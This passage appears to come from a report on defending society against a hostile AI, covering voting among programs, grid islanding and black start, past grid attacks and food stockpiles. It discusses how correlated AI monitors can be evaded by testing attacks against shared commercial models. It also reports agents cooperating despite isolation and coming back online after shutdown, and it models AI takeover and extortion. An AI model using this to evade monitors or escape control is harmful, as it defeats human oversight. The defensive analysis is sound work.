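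Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write, without talking to each other, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent mistakes would have produced only 127 such cases, according to the calculation in a blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Attending different universities didn't help, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. One shared mistake was to forget that three points can lie on a line in two different arrangements.

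Knight and Leveson concluded that voting helped less than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Each of 23 models from several companies wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected if their mistakes had been independent. The same geometry error appeared in all three languages and in programs by several companies' agents, but not in those by OpenAI's Codex.

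Ron and colleagues are nevertheless enthusiastic about voting, because when they formed every possible trio from the 48 programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. This two-thirds reduction is a real gain against accidents, but voting helps much less against an attacker that can choose what the program sees, because such an attacker needs only one case on which two of the three programs fail. Among single programs, 44% failed on at least one of the million cases, compared with 32% of trios, so voting cut the share of systems with a known usable flaw by little more than a quarter. The worst trios still failed on 419 cases, and an attacker that knew those cases could use them every time.

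Hugging Face's AI tools flagged the intrusion of July 2026. A company that wants to be safer next time might buy monitoring from two or three AI developers, but their models may well miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had been guessing. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the outcomes during training. Likely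 reasons for the shared errors include overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning methods.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. With a correlation of 0.8, about 8% would (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the second monitor adds little. Nobody has shown that missed attacks are as correlated as forecasting errors, and the real figure could be lower. But this calculation assumes that attacks arrive at random, and an attacker that can buy access to the same commercial models can test attacks against them until it finds one that they all miss.

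Buying from another supplier is therefore a weak form of diversity. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers search for causes that could disable all the units and change the designs to remove those causes. For a data centre, that might mean backing up the AI monitor with something that works on a different principle, such as a meter that trips when outgoing traffic exceeds a fixed limit. The meter doesn't interpret messages, so a cleverly worded one can't stop it from tripping.

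### When extra units do harm

Redundancy can also cause the accidents it is supposed to prevent. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about nuclear security in 2004. Extra guards may share a weakness, and each may pay less attention because others are watching. Managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. Adding guards also makes it more likely that one of them is a thief. If one guard in a hundred would help steal the material, the chance that a team includes such a person is about 5% with five guards and about 40% with 50.

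Defender AIs have the same problem, because they need access to whatever they protect. If five monitors have administrator rights, an attacker that hijacks one of them gains those rights. Copies of one model may also cooperate with each other in ways their owners didn't intend, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they were supposed to be isolated. The risk depends on what each unit is allowed to do. If a monitor can only raise an alarm, an attacker that hijacks it can only silence it, and the other four can still report. But if any one of the five can shut down the power station, each extra monitor gives the attacker another way to do it.

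### Limits that hold against any intelligence

If every design has flaws and a clever enough attacker finds them all, redundancy only delays the attack. But some barriers may hold even if the attacker is cleverer than the designer. Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a report for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligent AI are feasible because it would still face limits from computation, information theory and physics.

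They illustrate it with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI is trying to read. As the AI's assumed abilities grow, the pair take their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, which shifts each letter along the alphabet by a random amount that only the two of them know, with a fresh amount for every letter. If the AI intercepts a Q, it could stand for any letter with equal probability, so even a much more intelligent AI could not work out the message from the intercepted text. Alice and Bob must have shared as many random numbers as there are letters, beforehand and out of the AI's sight.

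An obvious objection is that people already get past safeguards like these. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet. Someone most likely carried it in on a USB stick, so the attackers got around the physical gap in the network through a person. Similarly, a one-time pad doesn't protect a message if the recipient reads it aloud to a convincing caller.

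Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect that attackers may try to persuade people, whom they describe as "side channels". They answer that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the attacker, especially where an action needs several people's approval. They hope to deny some attacks, delay others and expose the rest, so that people have time to respond, but they don't claim that any defence is perfect.

That more modest claim is convincing for what the limits cover. No amount of intelligence can decrypt a message protected by a properly used one-time pad or rebuild a wrecked 200-tonne transformer overnight. But most infrastructure isn't protected by such limits, and protecting it that way would take years of ordinary construction and administration by people who make mistakes. The limits are most useful as a source of diversity. A software lock and a physically disconnected cable are unlikely to share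 a flaw, so defeating the first does little to help an attacker defeat the second.

### Separation, secrecy and repair

Units with different designs still fail together if the attacker can reach them all by the same route. Two backup data centres with different software are effectively one if the same employee holds both passwords, or if both depend on one telephone exchange. Someone has to list what the units share, including suppliers, maintenance crews and automatic updates. Some of these shared risks are easy to reduce. An organisation that installs each update on a tenth of its machines and waits a day before updating the rest finishes slightly later, but loses only that tenth to a bad update. An attacker that knows about the delay can write an update that stays harmless until the other machines have installed it.

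Secrecy helps when the attacker has few strikes. Suppose a country keeps its emergency medicines in three of ten similar warehouses, and an attacker can destroy three. An attacker who knows where the medicines are can destroy them all, but one who has to guess has only a 1 in 120 chance of doing so and on average hits fewer than one of the warehouses that hold them. Brown and colleagues give a border security example in which a person trying to cross near Yuma, Arizona had an 11% chance of being caught when all the patrols and sensors were visible, and a 60% chance with hidden sensors and surprise roadblocks on the likeliest route. They add that this advantage fades as people learn where the hidden sensors and roadblocks are.

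An AI that can read delivery records and electricity bills would quickly find hidden stockpiles, so any records that reveal their locations have to stay off the networks it can reach. Secrecy also makes deterrence harder, though a government can announce how much it has stored without saying where.

Repair speed matters as much as the number of spares. Suppose a region has ten large transformers and needs seven, and an attacker can destroy one every eight days. If each takes 32 days to replace, four are out at any time after the first month, and the region is one short. If replacement takes 16 days, only two are out, and the same ten transformers are enough. Salmeron and Wood (2015), in *The Value of Recovery Transformers in Protecting an Electric Transmission Grid*, estimate that a grid may need many weeks or months to return to normal after an attack, so there is a lot of room to speed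 up repairs.

Fast repair helps less against an attacker that prepares quietly and strikes all its targets on the same day. In that case the region loses power as soon as more than three transformers fail, and repair speed affects only how long the outage lasts. The region therefore needs enough spare transformers to withstand the first attack and fast enough repairs to withstand later ones.

A repaired unit is no safer than before if the flaw is still there, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents got back online the day after testing resumed. Repair crews therefore have to find out how the attacker got in before they reconnect anything, which can take longer than fixing the machine.

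## Power grids that can separate and restart

Water pumps, phone masts, fuel stations and hospitals all need electricity, so a long blackout is one of the most damaging things an attacker could threaten. Islanding and black start limit the damage. Islanding means separating part of a grid and running it on its own generation, and black start means restarting a dead grid without outside electricity. Engineers developed both for storms and accidents, and a capable attacker would make both harder.

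### How a grid collapses

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. The frequency shows whether they are managing it. This is the rate at which the current alternates, normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and large generators spin in step with it. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines. They slow down and the frequency falls, at first by

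f × d / (2 × h) hertz per second.

Here f is the normal frequency, d is the shortfall as a share of generating capacity, and h is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply their full output. If a 50 Hz grid with h = 5 loses a tenth of its supply, the frequency falls by 0.5 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in two seconds. European grids start cutting off customers automatically at about that frequency. If solar panels have replaced many of the turbines and h is only 2, the frequency falls to 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds.

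Engineers call these deliberate cuts load shedding. They save the rest of the grid if they reduce demand fast enough. If they don't, power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse. Overloaded lines also disconnect, and their current moves to other lines, which may then overload. This chain of disconnections is called a cascade.

Load shedding, the deliberate cutting off of some customers, prevented a complete grid collapse in Texas and neighbouring states during the freeze of February 2021. According to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by staff of the US energy regulator FERC, an average of 34,000 megawatts (MW) of Texan generation, nearly half of the state's record winter demand, was out of action for more than two days. Grid operators cut off 23,418 MW of customer demand across the region, the largest deliberate cut in US history, and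 some Texans had no electricity for days.

Excess voltage, rather than a shortage of power, triggered the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids on 28 April 2025. Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current along the lines, has to stay within limits. Lightly loaded lines tend to raise it, and generators can hold it down if they are set up to respond. Many Spanish wind and solar plants were not set up to do this, and some conventional plants responded less than the rules required. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, identifies three large losses of generation: 355 MW around Granada, then 727 MW in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces one second after that. Each disconnection raised the voltage and caused more disconnections.

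The three losses add up to about 2,000 MW, less than 8% of the 25,638 MW of Spanish demand that lost power. In ENTSO-E's (2025) preliminary timeline, the collapse took 27 seconds from the first loss. Load shedding started but couldn't stop the collapse, because cutting off customers corrects a shortage of power but doesn't lower high voltage. It can even raise the voltage further by lightening the load on the lines.

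Operators' calculations that morning had shown that the grid met the N−1 rule. Many small solar installations also disconnected, and, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, the local network companies could not see their output in real time. No attacker was involved, but the case shows that losing a small amount of generation can bring down a national grid in the wrong conditions, and that people have no time to intervene once the cascade starts.

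### Keeping an island running

An island forms when switches open around an area that has its own generation, and the area can then no longer draw power from its neighbours. If a town's hospital, waterworks and telephone exchange need 2 MW and its solar panels are producing 0.45 MW when the switches open, something has to supply the other 1.55 MW within a fraction of a second. A battery is the usual choice. If the battery can deliver only 1 MW, the town must shed 0.55 MW of demand immediately or lose all power.

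After that, one machine usually controls the frequency by raising or lowering its output as demand changes, while the others share the remaining load. Staff at many power stations rarely have to do this. FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) reports that one Texan transmission company had problems with generators unfamiliar with this way of working. The company also said that nobody had a verified list of the plants that could work this way.

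A well-run island can still run out of energy. Suppose the town uses 2 megawatts (MW), its battery holds 8 megawatt-hours (MWh), and its solar panels average 0.45 MW over day and night. The battery must supply the remaining 1.55 MW, so it lasts about five hours. If the grid fails at sunset, the battery lasts only four hours because the panels produce nothing overnight. A diesel generator with 30,000 litres of fuel, roughly what one road tanker carries, adds about 111 MWh at 3.7 kilowatt-hours per litre.

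| Essential load | Gap left by solar | Battery alone | Battery and 30,000 litres of diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MW | 1.55 MW | 5 hours | 3 days |
| 1 MW | 0.55 MW | 15 hours | 9 days |
| 0.6 MW | 0.15 MW | 2 days | 1 month |
| 0.45 MW | none on average | as long as the weather is average | as long as the weather is average |

Doubling the battery would add only five hours at full load, while halving the load nearly triples the time, because the panels then cover a larger share of what remains. The last row depends on the weather. If a dark winter halves the panels' usual output, even a 0.45 MW load drains the battery in a day and a half and the diesel in about three weeks. Cutting the load also requires wiring that lets the town disconnect a shopping centre without disconnecting the hospital on the same cable, and that wiring would be difficult to install during a blackout.

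A country's grid can run disconnected from all others for weeks if it has enough generating capacity. Ukraine disconnected from the Russian grid on 24 February 2022 for a planned three-day test, and Russia invaded within hours. Ukraine and Moldova ran on their own until 16 March, when they joined the continental European grid. Ukraine had large nuclear and hydroelectric plants, and demand had dropped as factories closed and people fled, so a country without much spare capacity is unlikely to do as well.

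### Restarting a dead grid

Big power stations cannot usually start themselves, because their pumps and fans need electricity before the turbines produce any. So operators rebuild the grid in stages:

1. They start a plant that needs nothing from the grid. A hydroelectric plant may need only enough battery power to open its gates, and a small diesel engine can start some gas turbines.
2. They energise one route from this plant to a larger one, and use the power to start the larger plant. FERC calls the route a cranking path.
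3. They connect customers in small blocks. Too large a block drags the frequency down, while too little demand on long lines lets the voltage climb.
4. When two islands are ready to join, they match frequency, voltage and the timing of the alternating current on both sides before closing the switch.

A common rule of thumb in the US is to keep each block of reconnected load below 5% of the generation then running, so a grid with 100 MW running can add about 5 MW at a time. After a long outage, fridges and heaters all start together, so streets that normally draw 5 MW may draw 10 MW, and operators would have to connect half as many at each step.

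The Iberian restoration took this route, with help from abroad. According to ENTSO-E's timeline, Spain received power over a French line 11 minutes after the collapse and from Morocco 20 minutes later. Several Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun their black starts by about 13:30, and eight separate islands were operating in Spain by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Both of Portugal's black-start plants failed at first, and the country had no island of its own until 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the collapse. A line from Spain then sped up Portugal's recovery. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at about 04:00, and the Spanish operator Red Eléctrica (2025) had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

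The restoration went well, but France and Morocco had power to send, and nobody was trying to stop the work. If an attack blacked out most of Europe at once, every country would have to rely on plants like the two in Portugal.

Those plants often share a weakness, their reliance on natural gas. According to the news article *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*, all 28 of Texas's black-start units used gas as their main fuel in February 2021, and 82% of them, about 23, had an outage or a cut in output during that month's storm. In the December 2022 winter storm, more than 150 designated black-start units with a combined capacity of about 19,000 MW had outages, and 119 of them ran on gas, according to *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), a joint study involving NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards.

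The gas system needs electricity to process and move gas, so a total blackout could cut off fuel to the plants meant to restart the grid. FERC reports that the Texas grid operator's simulations showed it had enough black-start units, but they assumed that gas would keep flowing. Some units kept enough backup fuel on site to run at full output for 72 to 96 hours. That might be enough after an accident like the Iberian blackout, but an attacker who can disrupt fuel supplies may only have to wait a few days for the backup to run out.

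Restoration also depends on working telecommunications, because control rooms have to direct power stations and repair crews. Phone masts have batteries that last for hours at most. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, co-leader of the expert panel, called for telecommunications that keep working for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, and for more black-start tests. Spain needed about 16 hours to restore power, so 24 would have been enough there, but it would not be enough if the first attempt failed and crews had to begin again the next day.

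### What attackers have done to grids

In December 2015, attackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies could not reconnect them from their control rooms, so crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. Power was back within one to six hours, but the companies had to run much of their equipment manually for a long time afterwards.

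The old equipment helped because workers could still operate it by hand and knew how. The method also worked because the attack was small. One of the companies lost 30 substations. Fifteen crews that could each restore two substations in three hours would restore all 30 in that time, but they would need 300 hours, or more than 12 days, to restore 3,000. If an AI disabled thousands of substations at once, the length of the outage would depend mostly on how many trained crews the country had. Utilities that automated their substations have usually kept fewer trained crews.

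Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, in snowy and very cold weather, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national team that handles computer attacks, compares the operation to arson because its only purpose was destruction. The grid operator lost remote control of the farms, but they kept generating. At the heat plant, security software blocked the destructive program, and customers did not lose heat. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also reached a second heat and power plant.

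The wind and solar farms were resilient in that they kept producing electricity when they lost contact with their operator. This is a good default for a healthy grid with plenty of other plants to balance it. It is less useful in an island, where operators need to tell generators to produce more or less, or after a blackout, when plants that reconnect at the wrong moment can upset the balance. The attack also shows that small generators don't necessarily add much redundancy, since the operator lost remote control of all 30 farms in one morning. Units that share equipment or settings also share flaws, as the small solar installations in Spain did when they disconnected together.

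Small generators are much more useful against missiles. In June 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian strikes had destroyed 9,000 MW of Ukraine's generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. He announced plans to build up to 1,000 MW of gas-fired generation that year and another 4,000 MW later. Dispersing this capacity makes sense because one missile can wreck a 300 MW unit, while the same capacity in 5 MW units presents 60 targets. Ukrainian hospitals and waterworks have also installed their own small generators.

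Dispersal protects less against an AI attacker, who could use one flaw in a shared controller to attack all 60 units. If the units all burn gas from the same pipelines, an attacker could also stop them by cutting off the gas. Russia struck Ukrainian gas production repeatedly in 2025. Dispersing generation therefore helps most when the units use different controllers and fuels, and when staff can run each one from a panel on the machine with its network cable unplugged.

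### Restoring power during an attack

The Ukrainian, Polish and Iberian cases all ended within a day or so because nobody was able to undo the repairs, which a determined attacker would try to do. The US defence research agency DARPA prepared for this through its RADICS programme, which ran restoration exercises on Plum Island, New York, between 2017 and 2020. The November 2018 exercise simulated a grid that had been without power for weeks. Crews from power companies had to restart it from isolated generators, using real substation equipment, while a team of testers kept attacking their systems. Researchers tested emergency networks that did not rely on the utilities' own, and ways to detect false readings.

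The exercises gave crews practice that few could get elsewhere, because companies don't cut power to a city for training. But the exercises are weaker evidence about a national grid, since Plum Island's test grid was tiny and the testers were human and had to follow the rules of an exercise.

The best way to rebuild may also change when attacks continue. Suppose an attacker can knock out a connected grid every ten hours, and rebuilding it takes 16. The grid never comes back. If operators instead run hospitals and waterworks from separate islands that each take three hours to rebuild, those services have power for seven hours out of every ten, even if the attacker brings down every island each time. They would probably have power for longer, since the attacker would have to find and hit each island separately. Operators under attack therefore have a reason to stay in islands longer than they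 would after a storm. But separate islands can't send each other power, which can speed recovery, as it did in Portugal once Spain could send it power.

In that calculation the attacker only switches equipment off. An outage would last far longer if the attacker destroyed large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local networks. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers often build them to order. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported in 2024 that buyers waited 80 to 210 weeks for new ones. Salmeron and colleagues allowed 32 days to replace one, which is realistic only if a suitable spare already exists and a crew can move it.

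Spare transformers can be installed very quickly if this is planned in advance. In a 2012 trial, American engineers drove three emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in less than six days. These were smaller, modular units made to fit several kinds of site, and a stock of them would reduce the damage from a physical attack more than almost any other purchase. Stocks need protection too, since an attacker that can find the working transformers can probably find the spares. A country also needs enough heavy lorries, cranes and specialist crews to install several at once.

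No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed large transformers across a whole grid. The attacks described here switched off equipment and wiped data. Weeks-long blackouts are therefore harder to cause than day-long ones, at least for an attacker without weapons, robots or people on the ground.

### Three months without the internet

Governments have begun asking utilities to prepare to operate in isolation for long periods. *CI Fortify* (2025), from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, set a target for operators of essential services to be able to cut their vital control systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while continuing to deliver the service. They should also be able to rebuild those systems quickly if an attacker destroys them. In May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, started a similar initiative, also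 called CI Fortify. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to plan for isolated operation "for weeks to months" and to practise switching to manual control.

CISA's pessimistic assumptions suit planning for an AI attacker. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that operators should expect phones, internet, equipment suppliers and the services they rely on to be unreliable, and should expect intruders to already have some access to their control networks. The second assumption is realistic, since six US agencies confirmed in April 2026 that Iranian hackers were exploiting internet-connected control devices in water, energy and government services, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*.

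On 28 July 2026 the two agencies and their partners published joint advice on how to do it. In the version from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), operators first identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, and the customers who need it most, such as hospitals or military bases. They then map every connection to those systems and build points where staff can physically break it. Finally, they write a plan for cutting connections in stages as the danger grows, starting with remote access for staff at home and ending with complete separation. The agencies recommend keeping a paper copy, because staff may not be able to open the electronic one.

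The advice also includes testing all the vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal what it needs from the others. A control room can depend on an office server for the correct time, for example, without anyone noticing until the server is gone. Crowell & Moring also note that some equipment must contact a supplier's licensing server before staff can reinstall its software. A utility that has rehearsed everything except that step may be unable to rebuild its systems.

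Isolation also creates problems. Isolated systems miss security updates, and staff who bring in data on USB sticks may also bring in malicious code, as someone probably did in the Stuxnet case. In a crisis, every operator will want the same fuel, chemicals and repair specialists. Some utilities cover such large areas that they have to use phone companies' lines, and the agencies advise them to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt everything sent over them.

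The three-month target also covers isolation from networks, not supplies, so a power station cut off from the internet could still run out of fuel on the fourth day. The 2 MW town above would need about 900,000 litres of diesel, or 30 tankers, to run at full load for three months. If it cut its load to 0.6 MW, it would need about nine tankers. The guidance is not legally binding, and nobody has published a count of how many utilities could meet the target.

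### What a blackout threat is still worth

How much islands reduce an attacker's leverage depends on how long they last.

| Islands last | Harm they cap | Extra steps for the attacker | Threats that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Deaths in short outages, such as patients on ventilators | Keep the power off past the first restoration | Any blackout longer than a day or so |
| Weeks | Loss of water, hospital care and phones while crews rebuild control systems | Destroy transformers, stop fuel deliveries or attack each island | Shortages of food and medicine, closed factories |
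| Months | Most deaths from losing essential power, even while replacements for some transformers are on the way | Defeat many differently built islands, and keep doing it | Economic ruin, and attacks that don't need a blackout |

The earlier extortion formula, which compares the harm of obeying with the expected harm of refusing, puts rough numbers on this. Suppose the harm from a blackout equals the square of the number of weeks people spend without essential power, so that ten weeks does 100 in harm, and that handing over control of the government again does 80. If islands last only hours, the harm is still almost 100, and an attacker whose threat people believe gets what it wants. Islands that last two weeks cut the time without essential power to eight weeks and the harm to 64, so people should refuse even if they are certain that the attack will come.

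The calculation assumes that harm grows with the square of the blackout's length, and it ignores the harm people suffer while the islands are running, when most shops, factories and homes have no power. The result also depends on how long the attacker can keep the grid down. If the blackout lasts 20 weeks, the harm without islands is 400, and the islands have to last more than 11 weeks to bring it below 80. Spare transformers and trained crews matter as much as the islands do, because they shorten the blackout the islands must cover.

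Grid islands that last only hours can help in the first days of a takeover attempt, when the AI still depends on computers that people can find, but they do little against extortion. If control rooms, phone exchanges and government offices keep working through the first day or two, the people who can disconnect the AI still have light and a way to reach each other. For this purpose, supplying a few hundred well-chosen buildings matters more than supplying every home.

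Some data centres may also be able to run as islands, because companies now build them with their own gas turbines. An AI in one of these could black out the surrounding region without losing its own power. This weakens one natural restraint on such attacks and is a reason to fit these sites with the physical off switches that Gruetzemacher proposes for power stations.

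## Stockpiles and refuges

A blackout that outlasts the fuel and batteries of the grid's islands causes a food shortage, because lorries need diesel, mills and dairies need electricity, and most shops hold only a few days of stock. People can prepare by storing food and medicine for everyone. They can also keep a few people in a refuge, a place isolated and supplied well enough for its inhabitants to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild afterwards.

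### How long a stock lasts

A stockpile buys time until supply returns. A simple division gives the amount of time:

days of cover = stock / (rationed use per day − supply that continues per day)

Suppose a country of 10 million people has 900,000 tonnes of grain and normally uses 10,000 tonnes a day for food, animal feed and industry. If all new supply stops, the grain lasts 90 days. If the government reserves it for people, at 600 grams each a day (about 2,100 kilocalories), use falls to 6,000 tonnes a day and the grain lasts 150 days. If farms and fishing boats still provide the equivalent of 1,500 tonnes a day, it lasts 200 days.

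Whether a 200-day stockpile is enough depends on when supply returns. It will last if the next harvest is 180 days away. If the harvest is 260 days away, the country will be 60 days and 270,000 tonnes short, though it will have had more than six months to plant extra potatoes, repair its ports or find a seller.

The division also assumes that the grain reaches people. Moving 6,000 tonnes a day takes 300 full lorries, each with fuel, a driver and a destination. Medicines can be harder to stockpile because some need refrigeration. Manufacturers advise using most insulin within about four weeks of taking it out of the fridge, so a hospital with a 90-day supply and no electricity has about 28 days of usable insulin.

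A capable attacker could burn warehouses or stop the lorries, but spreading false reports would be easier. A report that the grain is poisoned might make people refuse it, and a rumour that it is running out might lead people to empty the shops before rationing starts. Officials can answer such reports more convincingly if they can test the grain on the spot and check it against a paper inventory.

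### Reserves in Finland, Switzerland and the United States

Finland has one of the best-known stockpiling systems. In *Finland is ready for the next crisis* (2025), Miika Ilomäki of the National Emergency Supply Agency describes reserves of wheat, oats, barley and rye meant to feed the population for nine months. Staff rotate the grain, removing the oldest first. The country also produces about 80% of its own food. The agency puts the fund behind the system at about €2 billion, or roughly €350 per person, most of it invested in the stockpiles. Azernews reports that the agency is also paying for backup generators at selected food shops so that people can still buy food in a blackout.

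The fund is separate from the ordinary state budget, which gives it some protection from cuts, but other authorities have still drawn on it. Finland's National Audit Office found in *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) that some authorities had set aside no money for critical work, so the supply agency paid for it, including salaries at the national cyber security centre. Households are less ready than the state. In a survey cited in the agency's *Overall situational picture of security of supply 16 December 2025* (2025), 54% of Finns said they could manage for 72 hours, as officially advised. About a third of those who considered themselves well prepared had not prepared for a long power or water cut.

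Switzerland requires private companies that import or first sell staple foods, fuels and certain medicines to keep stocks, typically enough for three to four months of normal use. The country has drawn on its antibiotic stocks several times in recent years because suppliers could not deliver. In 2019 the government proposed dropping coffee from the list of required goods because it contributes almost nothing to nutrition, but kept it after people objected.

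Britain relies more on the market. The UK's National Audit Office reports in *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) that businesses are responsible for their own resilience, and that the country produced about 60% of its food by value in 2025, using imported fertiliser and animal feed.

The American mask stockpile is the standard example of a reserve that was used and not refilled. The Strategic National Stockpile, which the US government keeps for health emergencies, sent out about 85 million N95 respirators (masks that filter out at least 95% of fine particles) during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace most of them. Its managers spent much of their limited budget on vaccines and drugs against anthrax and smallpox, which have few other buyers, and expected the market to provide masks. In early March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s and some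 5 million expired ones. Officials had estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year, or 9.6 million a day, so the usable masks would have lasted about 30 hours. Countries around the world then tried to buy masks at the same time, and China, which made about half the world's supply, initially kept most of its output.

By January 2022 the stockpile had more than 750 million N95s, enough for 78 days at the same rate, and the government was about to give away 400 million of them. Reserves tend to be fullest just after a crisis. An AI that could wait would therefore have a better chance if it attacked after a quiet decade, although one that expected its developer to replace it soon might not have that long. Rotation helps keep reserves full, because a miller who uses the oldest grain has to buy more to refill the store, whereas masks left in a warehouse expire.

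### Food after a loss of electricity

Even nine months of grain would not last through the worst damage to a grid, because replacing transformers could take years. Harvests would also shrink meanwhile, because factories would stop making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers et al., 2023) modelled how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat depend on these supplies and on machinery and irrigation. In the model, yields fell by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop, in the first year after a worldwide loss of electricity, while farmers rationed their remaining supplies. Once those supplies ran out, yields fell by 35% to 48%, and by up to 75% in some regions. The real losses would probably be larger, because the model lacked data on improved seed varieties.

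If the harvest fell by 40%, the remaining crops could in principle still feed everyone, provided people ate the grain that now goes to animals and biofuel. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2025) notes that only 55% of crop calories reach people directly. Stored food would help in the first year. If production stopped completely, world stocks would last just under a year, though wheat would run out in two to three months if this happened when stocks were at their lowest.

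Some countries would fare much better or worse than the averages. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, fed the yield losses into a model of the food trade and found that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their imports. The model cuts each country's exports in proportion to its lost harvest and adds no new trade routes, so it assumes that ships keep sailing and that no government hoards food. As a rough illustration, if Britain's imports halved and its own production fell by 40%, it would have about 56% of its normal food by value. It could improve on that by feeding less grain to animals.

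History is a poor guide to such a shortage, because trade has usually filled the gap. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues found that since 1961, crop production fell by an average of 29% in each country's worst year, while world production fell more than 5% below trend only once. An AI could attack many places at once, as the retired US Army officer George Franco argues in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He recommends local stocks of food, water, fuel and medicine because outside help may not come.

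*It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) proposes the term in its title for shortages that overwhelm both governments and companies, and calls for a research field to study them. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest area in which to improve resilience to an emergency shutdown, because researchers have already done much of the groundwork, but says that no state has acted on it.

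The risk of famine after a power outage depends heavily on how long the outage lasts. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled five linked kinds of infrastructure in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. After a cyberattack on the US grid, fair distribution of the available food might prevent famine. If a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere damaged the grid and recovery took a year, widespread famine could follow.

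### Farming without industry

A small group of researchers has worked out how people could grow food without industry during outages that outlast any affordable stockpile. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) assumes pre-industrial yields of about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare a year and concludes that this could feed everyone. A rough calculation supports that conclusion, since the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would yield about 2 billion tonnes a year, or some 2,600 kilocalories per person per day. But if a fifth of that went to rot, pests and seed for the next year, only about 2,100 would remain.

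*Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) suggests several ways to get extra food. People could plant more beans and other legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil, burn wood from landfills for its phosphorus and potassium, and eat crops that now go to animals. The paper estimates that these measures, together with more farmland, fishing from wind-powered ships and extracting calories from crop residues, could feed the world several times over. Many people would still live far from the food, so *Non-food needs if industry is disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) proposes moving them to it on ships fitted with sails and, on land, in cars pulled by animals.

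Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that many of these methods are untested and that probably only thousands of people know about them. They call for trials with people who have never farmed by hand, and for studies of how quickly workshops could make enough tools. Moving millions of people out of cities within weeks would be harder than any of the farming, and an attacker that could forge official instructions might send them to the wrong places.

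### A comparison with AI safety spending

The same paper compares the value of preparing for a loss of industry with the value of research into keeping advanced AI safe. The authors measure both by their effect on humanity's long-term future. They ran two models, one using a poll of the audience at a 2018 conference on effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and another using estimates by Anders Sandberg, one of the authors. Their average inputs for a near-total loss of industry were very different:

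| Input | Poll model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss each year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% |
| Part of that loss that preparation prevents | 40% | 3% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
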